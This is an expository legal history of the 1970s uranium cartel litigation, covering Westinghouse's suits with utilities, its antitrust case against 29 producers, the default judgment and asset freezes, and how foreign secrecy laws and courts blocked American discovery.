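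Ten of the utilities went to trial in Richmond in September 1977. Maher reports that Merhige rejected Westinghouse's defence and upheld the utilities' claims in late October 1978. His later opinion in the Florida case suggests one reason, though that case was about used fuel. He wrote that Westinghouse had taken "a calculated risk" when it gave Florida Power & Light the guarantees the utility demanded.

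Merhige left the amount of damages for a second stage and pressed the companies to settle before it began. He appointed William Spong, dean of the College of William and Mary's law school, to lead the negotiations. Merhige also took an active part, inviting the parties to his home and having their lawyers work at weekends.

The settlement with Virginia Electric and Power, which Merhige approved in June 1979, shows how Westinghouse avoided paying the full difference in cash. The contracts covered more than 14 million pounds of uranium. Westinghouse agreed to pay cash with a present value of $129 million, deliver 7.5 million pounds between 1980 and 1994, and provide other goods and services. The utility could also receive up to $48 million from any money Westinghouse won from the cartel's members.

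Virginia Electric valued the whole package at more than $380 million, which it said was as much as the original contracts were worth. Westinghouse put its cost at $202.2 million before tax. The Richmond Times-Dispatch noted that utilities usually valued a settlement more highly than Westinghouse did. Both figures could be accurate, because goods and services can be worth more to a customer than they cost the supplier. The utility's figure may also have included money that depended on the antitrust suit.

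In January 1980 Westinghouse reached an agreement in principle with Consolidated Edison of New York, after Merhige spent at least 12 hours watching the final negotiations. Counting this and two other tentative agreements, Westinghouse had settled 15 of the 17 lawsuits. Those 15 covered slightly more than 85% of the uranium the utilities had originally claimed. The settlements spared Westinghouse from buying the full shortfall at market prices. They also meant that for most of the uranium, no higher court decided whether a secret cartel could excuse a seller from delivering.

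### How the Mary Kathleen documents reached California

The Club's papers surfaced in August 1976, almost a year after Westinghouse's announcement. James Harding told the House subcommittee that someone had anonymously mailed them to the Australian branch of Friends of the Earth, an environmental group he had once worked for. On her way to Britain, one of its employees stopped in San Francisco and left a set, without a note, at Harding's office at the California Energy Commission in Sacramento while he was out.

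He sent two copies to the Justice Department, then released the papers to the press with Ronald Doctor of the Energy Commission and Leonard Ross of the Public Utilities Commission. Friends of the Earth had released them in Australia about ten days earlier. Westinghouse and its lawyers asked for copies and, according to the Monash case note, had them by September.

The subcommittee's counsel mentioned suspicions that someone had timed the leak to help Westinghouse. Harding replied that this might be true but he had no control over the timing. The hearing produced no evidence of who had sent the papers. Ross said that reporters from the New York Times and a San Francisco newspaper had confirmed with executives of Mary Kathleen or its affiliates that the papers were genuine, and that he knew of no denial.

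### What people in the industry already knew

Nuexco's George White testified that the trade journals had reported all the Club's meetings, prices and terms. Nuexco had grown suspicious in 1972, when its Canadian and Australian suppliers were all in Paris at the same time. A Canadian subscriber then told it who had attended the meetings and what they had decided. White did not trust this source at first, but the source kept turning out to be right. In January 1975, Forbes published an article describing the Club's basic activities and purpose.

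Yet the papers surprised many officials who regulated electricity prices. Ross said he and his fellow commissioners in California had not known of the cartel, and that regulators from Maine, Wisconsin and New Jersey called him after the release. He could not recall any discussion of a uranium cartel at the California legislature's long hearings on nuclear power in late 1975 and early 1976. He thought the utilities should have warned their regulators. The utilities may have had little reason to complain, since they could often pass higher fuel costs on to customers and still needed to buy from the producers.

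### Why publicity changed the legal position

A trade report that producers had met and discussed prices was weak evidence in court, especially if it came from an anonymous subscriber. The Mary Kathleen papers contained names, minutes and price lists, and showed that the members had coordinated their dealings with Westinghouse. A plaintiff could now accuse particular companies of particular agreements and ask a court for specific documents and witnesses.

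On 15 October 1976, Westinghouse filed an antitrust suit in Chicago against 29 producers and asked the Richmond court to request evidence from abroad. According to Harding, the suit was based largely on the papers.

The papers also made it harder for the participants to stay silent. On 22 September the Canadian government publicly acknowledged the arrangement and its own part in it. In October Gulf's president, James Lee, told the Chicago Tribune that Gulf's Canadian company had attended meetings "at the direction of the Canadian Government". After these admissions, the producers could no longer credibly deny that the Club had existed, but they could still argue that governments had compelled them to join or that it had not affected American prices.

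Other companies with unprofitable contracts could now blame the cartel too. United Nuclear had agreed to deliver more than 27 million pounds at $9 to $14 per pound to a former Gulf subsidiary and to General Atomic, which Gulf half owned. It sued General Atomic in New Mexico for $2.27 billion. According to Time, United Nuclear claimed that Gulf and General Atomic had both concealed what they knew about the role of Gulf's Canadian subsidiary in raising prices. This argument differed from impracticability because United Nuclear accused its own customer of deceiving it, while the utilities that bought from Westinghouse could answer that they had been victims themselves.

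### The grand jury and the charge against Gulf

The Justice Department had been looking into the uranium industry since mid-1975, according to both Harding and Ross, so the leak did not start its investigation. A grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides whether to bring serious federal charges, began work in Washington in June 1976. On 22 June it issued subpoenas to nearly every company in the industry, with 14 pages of requests covering 38 subjects. The leaked papers reached the department two months later.

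Westinghouse had a strong interest in seeing prosecutors win price-fixing convictions. The Wall Street Journal pointed out in September 1976 that the company could use them as evidence that it was the victim of a scheme it could not have anticipated.

In June 1977, testimony by Gregg, a former Gulf official, damaged Gulf's claim that it had been a reluctant member. Stars and Stripes (1977) reported that he admitted helping to fix prices. He had proposed raising them at a Club meeting in Johannesburg in January 1974, while he still worked for Gulf. The Canadian government's direction could explain why Gulf followed the Club's price list, but it is harder to see how it would have required a Gulf employee to propose higher prices.

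The grand jury finished its work in May 1978 without indicting anyone. The Justice Department instead charged Gulf Oil with a misdemeanour under the Sherman Act by filing an information, a formal charge that doesn't need a grand jury's approval. Congress had made price-fixing a felony in December 1974, with fines of up to $1 million for companies, but most of the Club's activity came before that. Under the earlier law, the maximum fine was $50,000, less than the Club had spent on its Paris office in 1973.

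## Westinghouse's antitrust suit against 29 producers

Gulf did not contest the criminal charge, and on 2 June 1978 the court fined it $40,000. According to *Unsolvable Conflicts*, a casebook chapter that draws on a 1981 article by Blechman, prosecutors had accused Gulf of conspiring with other producers to overcharge American middlemen and to refuse to sell to Westinghouse. Westinghouse's own lawsuit was a much greater threat, because Westinghouse based its claim on the roughly $2 billion that the utilities were demanding from it, and treble damages would raise that to $6 billion.

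### The defendants and the allegations

Westinghouse filed the suit in Chicago in October 1976, and it went to Judge Prentice Marshall. He counted 12 foreign and 17 American defendants in *In re Uranium Antitrust Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 1979). In the appeal judgment of the same name, Campbell (1980) counted nine foreign and 20 American companies. The counts probably differ because of Denison, Noranda and Gulf Minerals Canada, three Canadian companies that came to court to defend themselves.

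Westinghouse's suit left out some Club members, Uranex and the Canadian government's two companies, and included American producers such as Kerr-McGee, Anaconda and Homestake, which had no known part in the Club's meetings. Westinghouse needed the American companies for its theory that foreign and American producers had made a deal in 1973. United Nuclear was also a defendant, although it was suing General Atomic in New Mexico over the same cartel.

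Westinghouse alleged that the producers had agreed on prices at meetings in France, Australia, South Africa, the Canary Islands, England and Illinois. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) brought similar claims. Three of the TVA's suits joined Westinghouse's in July 1978 so that Marshall could handle the pretrial stages together, according to the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *In re Uranium Industry Antitrust Litigation* (1979).

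### The effects test

The Sherman Act covers trade with foreign nations, but Congress did not specify whether it applies to agreements that foreigners make abroad. In 1909 the Supreme Court doubted that the Act reached such agreements, in a dispute between two American companies over bananas in Central America. Courts later applied the Act to foreign schemes if some of the conduct took place in the United States and the parties were American.

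The Alcoa case of 1945 went further. European aluminium producers and a Canadian company had divided sales among themselves through a Swiss corporation, and from 1936 their quotas covered metal shipped to the United States. Judge Learned Hand held that the Act applied to such an agreement if the parties intended it to affect American imports or exports and it did. This rule became known as the effects test.

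The test was hard to apply to the uranium cartel because the Club had excluded the American market from its quotas and price rules, and American reactors could not use foreign uranium until 1977. However, the Club had also set higher prices for middlemen, and the most important middlemen were American. Prosecutors pointed out in the Gulf case that uranium bought by these companies generally entered the United States for processing, even if it was bound for a foreign reactor. The 1973 bargain that Westinghouse alleged would have been a more direct link to the American market, because the producers would have agreed on how to sell to American utilities.

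### Weighing other countries' interests

Under the effects test, an American court did not have to consider whether another country had approved the conduct. In Timberlane (1976), an American lumber company accused Bank of America of using the Honduran courts to cripple the company's business in Honduras. The federal appeals court for the western states called the effects test "incomplete because it fails to consider other nations' interests". It told the trial judge to ask first whether the Act covered the conduct, and then whether an American court should hear the case. The second question concerns comity, the restraint that one country's courts show towards another's laws and interests.

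Weis (1979), in *Mannington Mills, Inc. v. Congoleum Corporation*, applied the same approach to a dispute between two American flooring manufacturers. Mannington claimed that Congoleum had obtained patents in some 26 countries by making false statements about its chemicals and test results. It wanted an American court to award damages and stop Congoleum from enforcing the patents, even if they were valid in the countries that issued them. Weis held that the court had the power to hear the claim, but sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether to use that power.

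The Mannington judgment lists ten factors for that decision. Three concern the parties: their nationality, whether they intended or could foresee harm to American commerce, and how much of the conduct took place in the United States. Four concern the foreign country: how sharply its law or policy conflicts with American law, whether it offers its own remedy, whether a treaty covers the issue, and how the case might affect foreign relations. The last three are whether an order would force a company to break one country's law, whether the court could enforce the order, and whether the United States would accept a similar order from a foreign court.

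In the uranium case, a judge weighing these factors could reasonably have decided either way. Most of the known meetings took place abroad, several allied governments objected to the suit, and Canada had written the cartel's terms into its export rules. But Westinghouse had little hope of a remedy in the countries whose governments had backed the Club. If it could prove that the members had agreed to overcharge it or refuse to sell to it, that would show they had intended to harm an American company.

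### Why nine companies stayed away

Nine foreign defendants never answered the complaint. They were Rio Algom of Canada; RTZ and RTZ Services of Britain; Nufcor and Anglo American of South Africa; and Conzinc Riotinto, Mary Kathleen, Pancontinental and Queensland Mines of Australia. Five of the nine belonged to the RTZ group.

The companies maintained that the Chicago court had no authority over them, but they also had practical reasons to stay away. If they had taken part, Westinghouse could have demanded their documents and questioned their executives, while their governments were passing laws to keep that evidence at home. Taking part could also have put their assets outside the United States at risk. English courts generally enforced a foreign money judgment only if the defendant had been present in the foreign country or submitted to its courts. In the mid-1970s the English Court of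 Appeal held that even asking a foreign court to decline a case could count as submitting to it.

According to Marshall, one of the nine told its agent to tear up each page of the summons and complaint, and the agent did so.

The strategy did not protect property in the United States. RTZ and Rio Algom had valuable American subsidiaries, including a uranium mine in Utah, and an American court could seize these assets without a foreign court's help.

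### The default judgment

In American civil procedure, a defendant who ignores a complaint admits its factual allegations, apart from the amount of damages. The court recorded the nine companies' default on 2 February 1977. That August, Westinghouse asked for a final judgment that they were liable.

The defendants who had appeared objected, relying on Frow v. De La Vega, an 1872 Supreme Court decision about eight people accused of conspiring to take a tract of land by fraud. One of them, Frow, missed the deadline to answer, and the trial court awarded the land to De La Vega. The other defendants then went to trial and won, so the land belonged to De La Vega under one decision and not under the other. The Supreme Court called this result absurd and ruled that a court should not enter a final judgment against an absent conspirator until it had tried the rest.

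On 3 January 1979, Marshall granted Westinghouse's request anyway. He accepted that the rule in Frow covered alleged conspirators such as the uranium producers, but thought that changes to the federal rules in 1961 let him weigh it against the needs of modern litigation. A trial of the other defendants was several years away, and the absent companies might move their assets before then. They had also stayed away deliberately, whereas the defendant in Frow had blamed sickness and a misunderstanding.

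Westinghouse also wanted detailed findings of fact, partly to persuade foreign courts to recognise the judgment. Judge Marshall of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois refused, reasoning that the absent companies could still challenge his jurisdiction in other courts, whatever he wrote. He also feared that the findings would prejudice the defendants who had appeared. Removing all references to those defendants, he wrote, would be like staging a play "without including all the major characters". The judgment therefore established the nine companies' liability without any evidence of what they had done.

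### The transfers to Canada

Nine days later, Westinghouse told the court that RTZ and others were probably about to remove assets from the United States. On 15 January Marshall temporarily prohibited the nine companies from transferring more than $10,000 out of the country. Notice of the order reached RTZ in London and Rio Algom in Canada on 17 January. Within hours, RTZ told employees of its subsidiaries to move as much money as possible from American bank accounts to Canada.

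Most of what followed involved Atlas Alloys, an American metals company owned by RTZ's subsidiary Rio Algom. Atlas Alloys owned the American company that ran the Utah mine. It was not a defendant, but it sent about $3.2 million to Rio Algom in apparent violation of the order.

On 24 January Marshall replaced the temporary order with a longer-lasting injunction that required 20 days' notice of any transfer above $10,000. About a month later, Atlas Alloys gave notice that it would pay Rio Algom $1.6 million it had owed for some time. While Marshall was considering whether to allow this, Atlas Alloys wrote Rio Algom 124 cheques, each for slightly less than $10,000, totalling about $1.2 million. By the time Westinghouse discovered the practice, Atlas Alloys had written 481 cheques worth $3.9 million.

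In March, Marshall blocked the $1.6 million payment and ordered Atlas Alloys to place the money in a trust account with the court. He found that five of Atlas Alloys' six top officers and directors held the same positions at Rio Algom, and he treated all of Atlas Alloys as one of Rio Algom's assets. In May he required the court's approval for transfers of any size. In June he extended similar controls to the Utah mining company, which was defending itself in the suit.

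Atlas Alloys and the mining company appealed, arguing that the court was seizing property before it had decided how much anyone owed. Campbell upheld all the injunctions because the default judgment would have been worthless without them. In 1945 the Supreme Court had overturned a similar freeze on the assets of De Beers, the diamond company, but the government had obtained that freeze on unproven allegations, whereas the court here was protecting a judgment on liability that it had already entered.

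### The governments' briefs

The governments of Australia, Canada, South Africa and Britain filed briefs in the appeal as friends of the court, without becoming parties. They asked the appeals court to send the case back so that Marshall could examine the case's international consequences. Britain argued that after Timberlane and Mannington, courts could no longer treat the Alcoa test as settled law.

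Canada explained its objections more fully in a brief to the U.S. Supreme Court in the General Atomic case. In the brief, quoted in the Canadian Competition Policy Record's *U.S. Supreme Court Unmoved by Canadian Government Brief on Uranium Marketing*, Canada found it "highly objectionable" that American courts might impose liability for what its uranium industry had done outside the United States, under Canadian law and in line with national policy. But it accepted that courts could examine conduct that went beyond the government's involvement. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 1981.

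### The appeals court's answer

In February 1980 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, rejected the governments' request. Judge Campbell read Timberlane as adding a second step to the effects test rather than replacing it. Because nobody had yet established any facts, he had to assume that Westinghouse's allegations were true. The allegations were enough for jurisdiction because they described a scheme carried out partly in the United States and meant to affect the American uranium market.

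On the second step, Campbell held that the decision lay within Marshall's discretion. The factors listed in Mannington were not binding in his circuit, and Marshall had relied on three others: the complexity of the case, the seriousness of the charges and the companies' refusal to cooperate. Unlike the defendants in Timberlane and Mannington, the nine uranium companies had not come to court to dispute jurisdiction, so Marshall would have had to make detailed findings about businesses that refused to provide evidence.

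Campbell also rebuked the governments. He called it shocking that they had "subserviently presented" the absent companies' case for them.

Campbell's rebuke for filing briefs seems unfair, at least to Canada. By its own account, Canada had switched from diplomatic notes to briefs on the advice of the State Department, which was following guidance from the Supreme Court.

### Critics and defenders

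The most serious criticism concerns the three factors. The case note *Unsolvable Conflicts* argues that the appeals court expressly allowed a trial judge to ignore conflicts with foreign law and policy, even though four governments had described those conflicts in their briefs. Marshall's January 1979 opinion supports this complaint, because he gave his three reasons for entering judgment against companies that had failed to appear and did not discuss other countries' interests. Campbell acknowledged that Marshall had done this three-factor analysis for the default judgment, but treated the decision to exercise jurisdiction as implicit in it.

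The difficulty of getting evidence from the nine companies was also only a partial excuse, because Marshall could have considered much of what Mannington requires without their help. The Canadian regulation was public, the governments could describe their own policies, and the State Department could have advised on foreign relations.

The American position also seems inconsistent. In April 1981 the U.S. Senate passed a bill to protect approved American export companies from antitrust suits. If a Canadian court had awarded treble damages against such a company, the American government would probably have protested just as strongly.

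Kadish's *Comity and the International Application of the Sherman Act* (1982) argues that courts should reject, or at least limit, the Timberlane approach because its practical difficulties may be insurmountable and it encourages judges to enter politics. In the uranium case, a judge applying Mannington would have had to decide whether Canada's interest in keeping its mines open outweighed the American interest in punishing price-fixing, with no legal rule for comparing the two.

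Defenders could also point out that the nine companies were free to come to court, as other Canadian producers did to raise the same objections. If companies could stay away, have their governments argue for them and then win because the court knew too little, every foreign defendant would have a reason to do the same.

The appeals court had good reason not to reward the absent companies, but the companies' behaviour had little to do with the governments' interest in their own export policies. The court could have upheld the default and still asked Marshall to address that interest.

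### Foreign state compulsion

In the same judgment, Campbell remarked that the foreign governments sympathised with the absent companies, but that there was "no claim" the governments had mandated the alleged conduct. This mattered because the defence of foreign state compulsion requires a government order.

In 1970 a federal court in Delaware excused companies that Venezuela's government had forced to join a boycott. Judge Weis wrote in Mannington that this defence applies only if foreign law compelled the violation, so that the company could not lawfully have refused, and if the government's order was fundamental to the scheme rather than peripheral.

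A related doctrine, act of state, prevents American courts from ruling on the validity of what a foreign government does in its own territory. A company invoking compulsion argues only that it had no lawful way to disobey the government's order, and does not ask the court to judge the order itself.

Campbell's remark was reasonable for eight of the nine companies, whose governments are not known to have ordered them to follow the Club's rules. The ninth, Rio Algom, had been directed by the Canadian government to follow them from August 1972. Rio Algom was not in court to say so, but the Canadian government had repeatedly told American judges about its own role.

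Even so, Rio Algom and Gulf would have had trouble proving compulsion, because the direction came after the producers had agreed on quotas and prices. It also exempted exports to the United States, so it could not have required an agreement about the American market.

Rio Algom faced a further problem, because it was one of the three producers that had asked in Johannesburg for the regulation. In a 1927 case, American banks had persuaded Mexico to pass laws that helped them monopolise American imports of sisal, a fibre used to make rope. The Supreme Court refused to let those laws protect the banks. Westinghouse could have argued that Rio Algom had likewise arranged to be compelled. Rio Algom could have answered that a Canadian official, Jack Austin, had prompted the request.

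Gulf had not joined the request and had a better argument. In the TVA suit, it claimed that Canada, France, South Africa and Australia had mandated the cartel's actions. Marshall refused in December 1980 to end the case on that basis, but left Gulf free to raise the defence at trial. Gulf then asked the Supreme Court to stop the proceedings, arguing that they were damaging American foreign relations, as NZPA-Reuter's *Top U.S. court refuses to halt anti-trust suit* (1981) reported. The Justice Department opposed the request on behalf of TVA, a federal agency, and the Court turned it down without giving reasons.

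### One award of damages

Westinghouse wanted to move straight from the default judgment to a hearing on how much the nine companies owed. Marshall agreed, but the appeals court stopped him.

Campbell based this ruling on joint and several liability, under which each conspirator can be made to pay all of the plaintiff's damages. He did not think Frow prevented a default judgment, because different findings about who had joined a conspiracy could be consistent. Nine companies might have fixed prices without the other 20. But Westinghouse had suffered only one loss. If one hearing put it at $1 billion and a later one at $2 billion, a court could not sensibly hold every conspirator responsible for the same damage.

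Westinghouse could therefore permanently drop its claims against the defendants who had appeared and seek damages from the nine immediately, or wait until a trial had decided whether those defendants were liable. Dropping the claims would have excluded wealthy American companies such as Gulf and Getty, leaving Westinghouse to rely on whatever assets the nine still had within reach. It kept all its claims and waited.

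Judge Luther Swygert reached the same result for a different reason. He thought Frow did apply, and that the court should not have entered judgment against the nine until the trial was over. But he agreed that their failure to appear was enough to justify freezing their assets.

### The pressure to settle

Joint and several liability gives defendants a strong reason to settle before the others do. If ten companies of equal size cause a loss of $100 million, the court triples it to $300 million, or $30 million each if split equally. If nine of them settle for a total of $20 million, the court subtracts that from the $300 million, and the last company may owe the remaining $280 million.

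Even if that company thinks it has only a one-in-five chance of losing at trial, its expected cost is $56 million, nearly twice its equal share. It could therefore rationally pay more than $30 million to settle a case that it will probably win. If courts subtracted settlements before tripling the loss, its maximum bill would be (100 − 20) × 3, or $240 million, which is $40 million less than when they subtract settlements afterward.

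A company that paid the full damages could not recover any of the money from the others. The Supreme Court confirmed in Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials in May 1981 that federal law gives antitrust conspirators no right to contribution from one another. Campbell noted that some commentators already considered joint and several liability inappropriate for price-fixing, but he applied it and warned that the nine companies might have to bear the full damages.

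### Was Westinghouse the right plaintiff?

Westinghouse also had reasons to settle. The defendants argued that it could not sue for price-fixing at all because of Illinois Brick, a Supreme Court decision from June 1977, eight months after Westinghouse filed its complaint. In that case, the state of Illinois and hundreds of local governments accused concrete block manufacturers of fixing prices, but they had paid contractors for buildings made with the blocks rather than buying the blocks directly. The Court held that only direct purchasers could recover damages for an overcharge, because tracing how much of it each buyer had passed on would be too complicated, and because manufacturers might otherwise have to pay for the same overcharge twice.

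Westinghouse had bought little uranium at the high prices. Most of its loss came from what it owed the utilities for failing to deliver. If the court treated this loss as an indirect overcharge, the claim might fail under Illinois Brick. But if the Club had agreed not to sell to Westinghouse, the boycott had harmed the company directly, and that objection would be weaker.

The appeals court did not decide the point, and cited the uncertainty as another reason to postpone the hearing on damages. Gulf raised the same objection against TVA. Marshall rejected it, and Gulf then sought permission to appeal, according to his order in *In re Uranium Antitrust Litigation*.

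*Time* had suggested that some of the roughly 30 million households and businesses paying more for electricity might sue too. *Illinois Brick* made such suits unlikely to succeed under federal law, because these customers had bought electricity from utilities, not uranium from the producers.

Westinghouse would also have had to prove that the cartel had caused its losses. Gulf told Time magazine that Westinghouse itself had caused much of the price rise by scrambling to buy uranium to fill its contracts. A jury would have had to separate the cartel's effect on prices from that of Westinghouse's buying and the other causes.

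### The settlements of 1980 and 1981

The defendants began to settle before the trial, which was due in September 1981. Homestake and Getty settled with Westinghouse a few weeks before Gulf, which announced its settlement on 29 January 1981. The Canadian Competition Policy Record's *Easing of U.S. Antitrust Enforcement Activity Likely Under Republicans* quotes The Economist's view that Gulf had "got off distinctly lightly" and that Westinghouse was probably more anxious to settle than Gulf was. A Gulf official cited the uncertainty of a jury trial. Gulf also faced penalties for failing to produce documents that Canadian law prevented it from releasing.

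Rio Algom, Noranda and Denison settled with both Westinghouse and TVA in March. By then, Westinghouse had settled with or dropped its claims against 24 of the 29 defendants, according to Multinational Monitor's *Westinghouse Suit*. Of the nine companies that had refused to appear, only Queensland Mines remained in the case. The other remaining defendants were Anaconda, Engelhard, Phelps Dodge and Phelps Dodge's subsidiary Western Nuclear.

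These settlements brought Westinghouse more than $100 million in cash and the right to buy 23 million pounds of uranium on favourable terms. The cash was about 5% of the $2 billion it had originally claimed, before any tripling of damages. The purchase rights may have been worth as much or more, since a discount of $5 a pound would have saved $115 million. The 23 million pounds also equalled about a third of Westinghouse's original shortfall, and the company still had to deliver uranium to utilities under its own settlements.

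TVA recovered less in its early settlements. It was seeking more than $100 million over three contracts for 21 million pounds of uranium. By June 1981 several defendants had paid it $2 million, renegotiated one contract and cancelled another.

No court decided after a trial whether the producers had violated American antitrust law. The only judgment on their liability was against the nine absent companies, and Marshall entered it without hearing evidence.

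## How governments kept evidence from American courts

To prove its case, Westinghouse needed more than the Mary Kathleen papers. It also needed the other members' records and sworn testimony from people who had attended the Club's meetings. Most of this evidence was outside the United States. Westinghouse could ask foreign courts to collect it, or ask American courts to order companies under their jurisdiction to hand it over. Foreign courts provided almost no evidence. American judges were more willing to help, but they could only punish a company for withholding documents, not force a foreign government to release them.

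### Letters rogatory

A court cannot compel a witness who lives in another country to testify. It can send letters rogatory, which ask a court in that country to take the evidence under its own rules. Fowler (1979), in *Letters Rogatory*, explains that the receiving court usually agrees, out of comity and because the requesting court promises the same help in return, but may refuse if helping would harm its own country's sovereignty.

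American requests for evidence often met resistance abroad because American litigants can demand inadmissible material that might lead to admissible evidence. In 1956 an English court refused such a request in a case brought by the Radio Corporation of America, calling it a "fishing proceeding". Canadian courts adopted the ruling.

Merhige, the judge in Richmond, issued letters on 21 October 1976 asking courts in Canada, Australia and England for evidence. At this stage Westinghouse wanted the evidence for its impracticability defence against the utilities.

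An Ontario court refused the request in June 1977. Judge Robins accepted that American letters nearly always involve some pre-trial discovery, and he did not want to be too strict. But he had read a transcript in which Merhige said he did not know how relevant the evidence would be. Merhige had added, "It may lead to something." Robins also doubted that Westinghouse mainly wanted the evidence for Richmond. The company had filed its antitrust suit in Chicago on the day it applied for the letters, and the grand jury in Washington had subpoenaed whatever Westinghouse obtained.

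Robins gave a second reason, which redrafting could not have fixed. The Canadian government had asked its producers to join the marketing arrangement as a matter of public policy. He thought a Canadian court should not help a foreign court decide whether conduct on behalf of the Canadian government had broken foreign law.

### Rio Tinto-Zinc v. Westinghouse

English courts were more helpful at first. The letters asked for documents from two companies in the RTZ group and testimony from seven people connected with them. On 28 October 1976 a High Court official ordered them to comply. They challenged it and lost three times, the last in the Court of Appeal on 26 May 1977.

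By then Merhige had sent a supplement stating that he wanted the evidence for the trial itself. Lord Denning, who presided over the Court of Appeal, said it was "our duty and our pleasure" to assist. The Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty on such requests, gave Britain the right to refuse requests for pre-trial discovery. Fowler points out that the court wrongly assumed Britain had not used this right.

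Even this friendly court narrowed the request. Under a 1975 British statute, a judge could order someone to produce particular documents for a foreign court, but could not make them disclose what relevant documents they had. A judge could therefore order RTZ to produce the minutes of a specified meeting, but not everything in its files about uranium prices.

The witnesses began appearing at the American embassy in London in June. In *The Westinghouse Uranium Case* (1979), Merhige recalls that the first transcripts he received were full of arguments between lawyers instead of answers. The lawyers then telephoned and asked him to preside in person, so he flew to London. The secretary of the Uranium Institute, a Mr Price, testified freely. The RTZ witnesses gave their names and then invoked their Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination.

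The 1975 statute allowed a witness to claim a privilege under either country's law, and the grand jury's investigation meant that the witnesses faced a real risk of prosecution. On 14 June Merhige ruled that they could claim the American privilege even though they were British subjects giving evidence in Britain.

The RTZ companies could not use the Fifth Amendment, which protects only individuals, so they relied on an English rule that let a company withhold documents that might expose it to a penalty. The European Commission could fine British companies for price-fixing because Britain had joined the European Economic Community. RTZ released six documents and claimed privilege over the rest.

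### The offer of immunity

The Justice Department wanted the testimony for its grand jury. Right after Merhige's ruling, two of its antitrust lawyers flew overnight to London with a letter promising not to prosecute the witnesses based on what they said. Witnesses who no longer had to fear prosecution would lose their privilege against self-incrimination and have to answer.

Merhige thought the letter would bind the department, but it did not follow the procedure in the American immunity statute. If the witnesses still refused to answer, an English court would have to decide whether to punish them. He thought that court deserved to know that the request had the full authority of the American government and did not depend on one judge's discretion. He told the department that he would have to grant immunity if it applied in the proper form.

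It did so in July, with the Attorney General's approval, although its stated policy was not to grant immunity to witnesses in private lawsuits. Merhige made the order on 18 July. A week later Kenneth Bayliss, who had been the first RTZ witness to refuse, returned to the embassy, refused again, and said he wanted the English courts to decide.

### The House of Lords decides

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, heard nine days of argument in October and ruled on 1 December 1977. According to the Monash case note, a three-to-two majority would have enforced the request for specified documents, but not the request for whole categories of them, and a four-to-one majority would have let Westinghouse question the named witnesses.

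All five Law Lords upheld RTZ's claim to withhold its documents. Westinghouse had argued that the European Commission already knew about the cartel and had done nothing, so the papers would not make a fine more likely. The Lords held that RTZ needed only reasonable grounds to fear a penalty, and that the Commission's inaction did not remove those grounds. They also upheld the witnesses' right to rely on the Fifth Amendment.

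The judges then noted that the 1975 statute allowed English courts to help with a foreign criminal case only after proceedings had begun, and the grand jury was still deciding whether to charge anyone. The Justice Department could not have requested the evidence directly, so it was trying to get it through Westinghouse's civil case.

Britain's Attorney General, Sam Silkin, told the House of Lords that American antitrust investigations of people and companies outside the United States infringed British sovereignty. Lord Wilberforce agreed that an English court should consider the British government's policy, since the American government had acted for reasons of its own public policy. In antitrust, he said, one state might wish to defend "what it is the policy of another state to attack".

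The formal orders in *Rio Tinto-Zinc Corporation v. Westinghouse Electric Corporation* cancelled the High Court's order with effect from 18 July 1977, the day Merhige granted immunity. This date suggests that the majority considered the narrowed request acceptable until the American government intervened. A case summary, *In re Westinghouse Uranium Contract*, quotes the ruling that a court need not refuse evidence just because someone may use it in another case. So the Chicago lawsuit would probably not have led the London courts to refuse Westinghouse's request, although it had counted against the company in Ontario.

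The Justice Department wanted to remove the witnesses' last excuse for silence, but its involvement gave the Lords a reason to end the whole process. Even without that involvement, Westinghouse would probably have gained little, because the witnesses would have kept their Fifth Amendment privilege and the companies could still have cited European fines.

An American court had recently given more help to a foreign investigation. In 1976, a Tokyo judge sent letters rogatory to California, asking for witnesses to be questioned on behalf of prosecutors investigating payments by the aircraft maker Lockheed to Japanese citizens. A federal appeals court allowed the questioning, although the prosecutors had not yet decided whether to bring charges. But the American and Japanese governments had agreed on procedures for helping each other in that case, whereas the British government opposed the uranium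 investigation.

### The secrecy laws of 1976

The Canadian government issued the Uranium Information Security Regulations on 23 September 1976, before its courts had ruled and one day after it publicly acknowledged the marketing arrangement. It issued them under the Atomic Energy Control Act, which it had also used to enforce the Club's prices and quotas.

Canada's regulations prohibited the release of documents about uranium marketing between 1972 and 1975, and any communication that would reveal their contents. A holder could disclose them only if the energy minister consented or Canadian law required it. Offenders faced fines and imprisonment. Canada maintained that the cartel had excluded the American market, but Justice Payne (1980) of the New Mexico Supreme Court observed in *United Nuclear Corp. v. General Atomic Co.* that the regulations were broad enough to cover an American company's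 uranium business inside the United States.

Two months later the government directed companies to deposit the documents with the energy ministry in Ottawa. An American lawyer for Uranerz's Canadian subsidiary asked to see his client's papers there. The ministry would not consider his request unless he provided a written opinion that no American court could make him reveal what he had read. He could not honestly give one, so he dropped it.

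Australia passed the Foreign Proceedings (Prohibition of Certain Evidence) Act in 1976, and South Africa also prohibited disclosure. Judge Marshall in Chicago found that Canada, Australia and South Africa had adopted and revised their measures between 1976 and 1978 for the express purpose of frustrating American courts' jurisdiction over the alleged cartel. Swiss law, by contrast, protected business secrets in general, and a company could disclose a secret if everyone with an interest in it agreed.

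In November 1979 Marshall described how willing each government was to make exceptions:

| Country | Position on releasing documents |
|---|---|
| Canada | Had refused every request, would not amend its regulations, and would not promise to refrain from prosecuting |
| Australia | Had refused every earlier request; its Attorney-General was considering three more |
| South Africa | Had let Westinghouse inspect one company's documents and was considering a request from another |
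| Switzerland | Consent from those with an interest was enough, and Gulf expected to get it soon |

Canadian officials told companies that they had no authority to grant waivers. This seems inconsistent with the regulations, which provided for the energy minister's consent.

### Papers held by subsidiaries

American courts could order a company to produce documents it controlled abroad, so Westinghouse could seek evidence through a multinational's American subsidiary instead of through foreign courts. It tried this in Utah during the contract litigation. According to Quimbee's case summary, *In re Westinghouse Electric Corporation Uranium Contracts Litigation*, Westinghouse subpoenaed business records from Rio Algom's American mining subsidiary and testimony from its president, George Albino, who lived in Canada.

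The subsidiary replied that complying would break Canadian law. The Utah court ordered it to comply anyway, and Canada refused the subsidiary's request for permission. The court then held the subsidiary in contempt and fined it $10,000 a day. In October 1977 a federal appeals court overturned the penalty as an abuse of discretion. The Canadian regulations had thus protected a company even in an American court, although at that point the company was only a witness and Westinghouse was not suing it.

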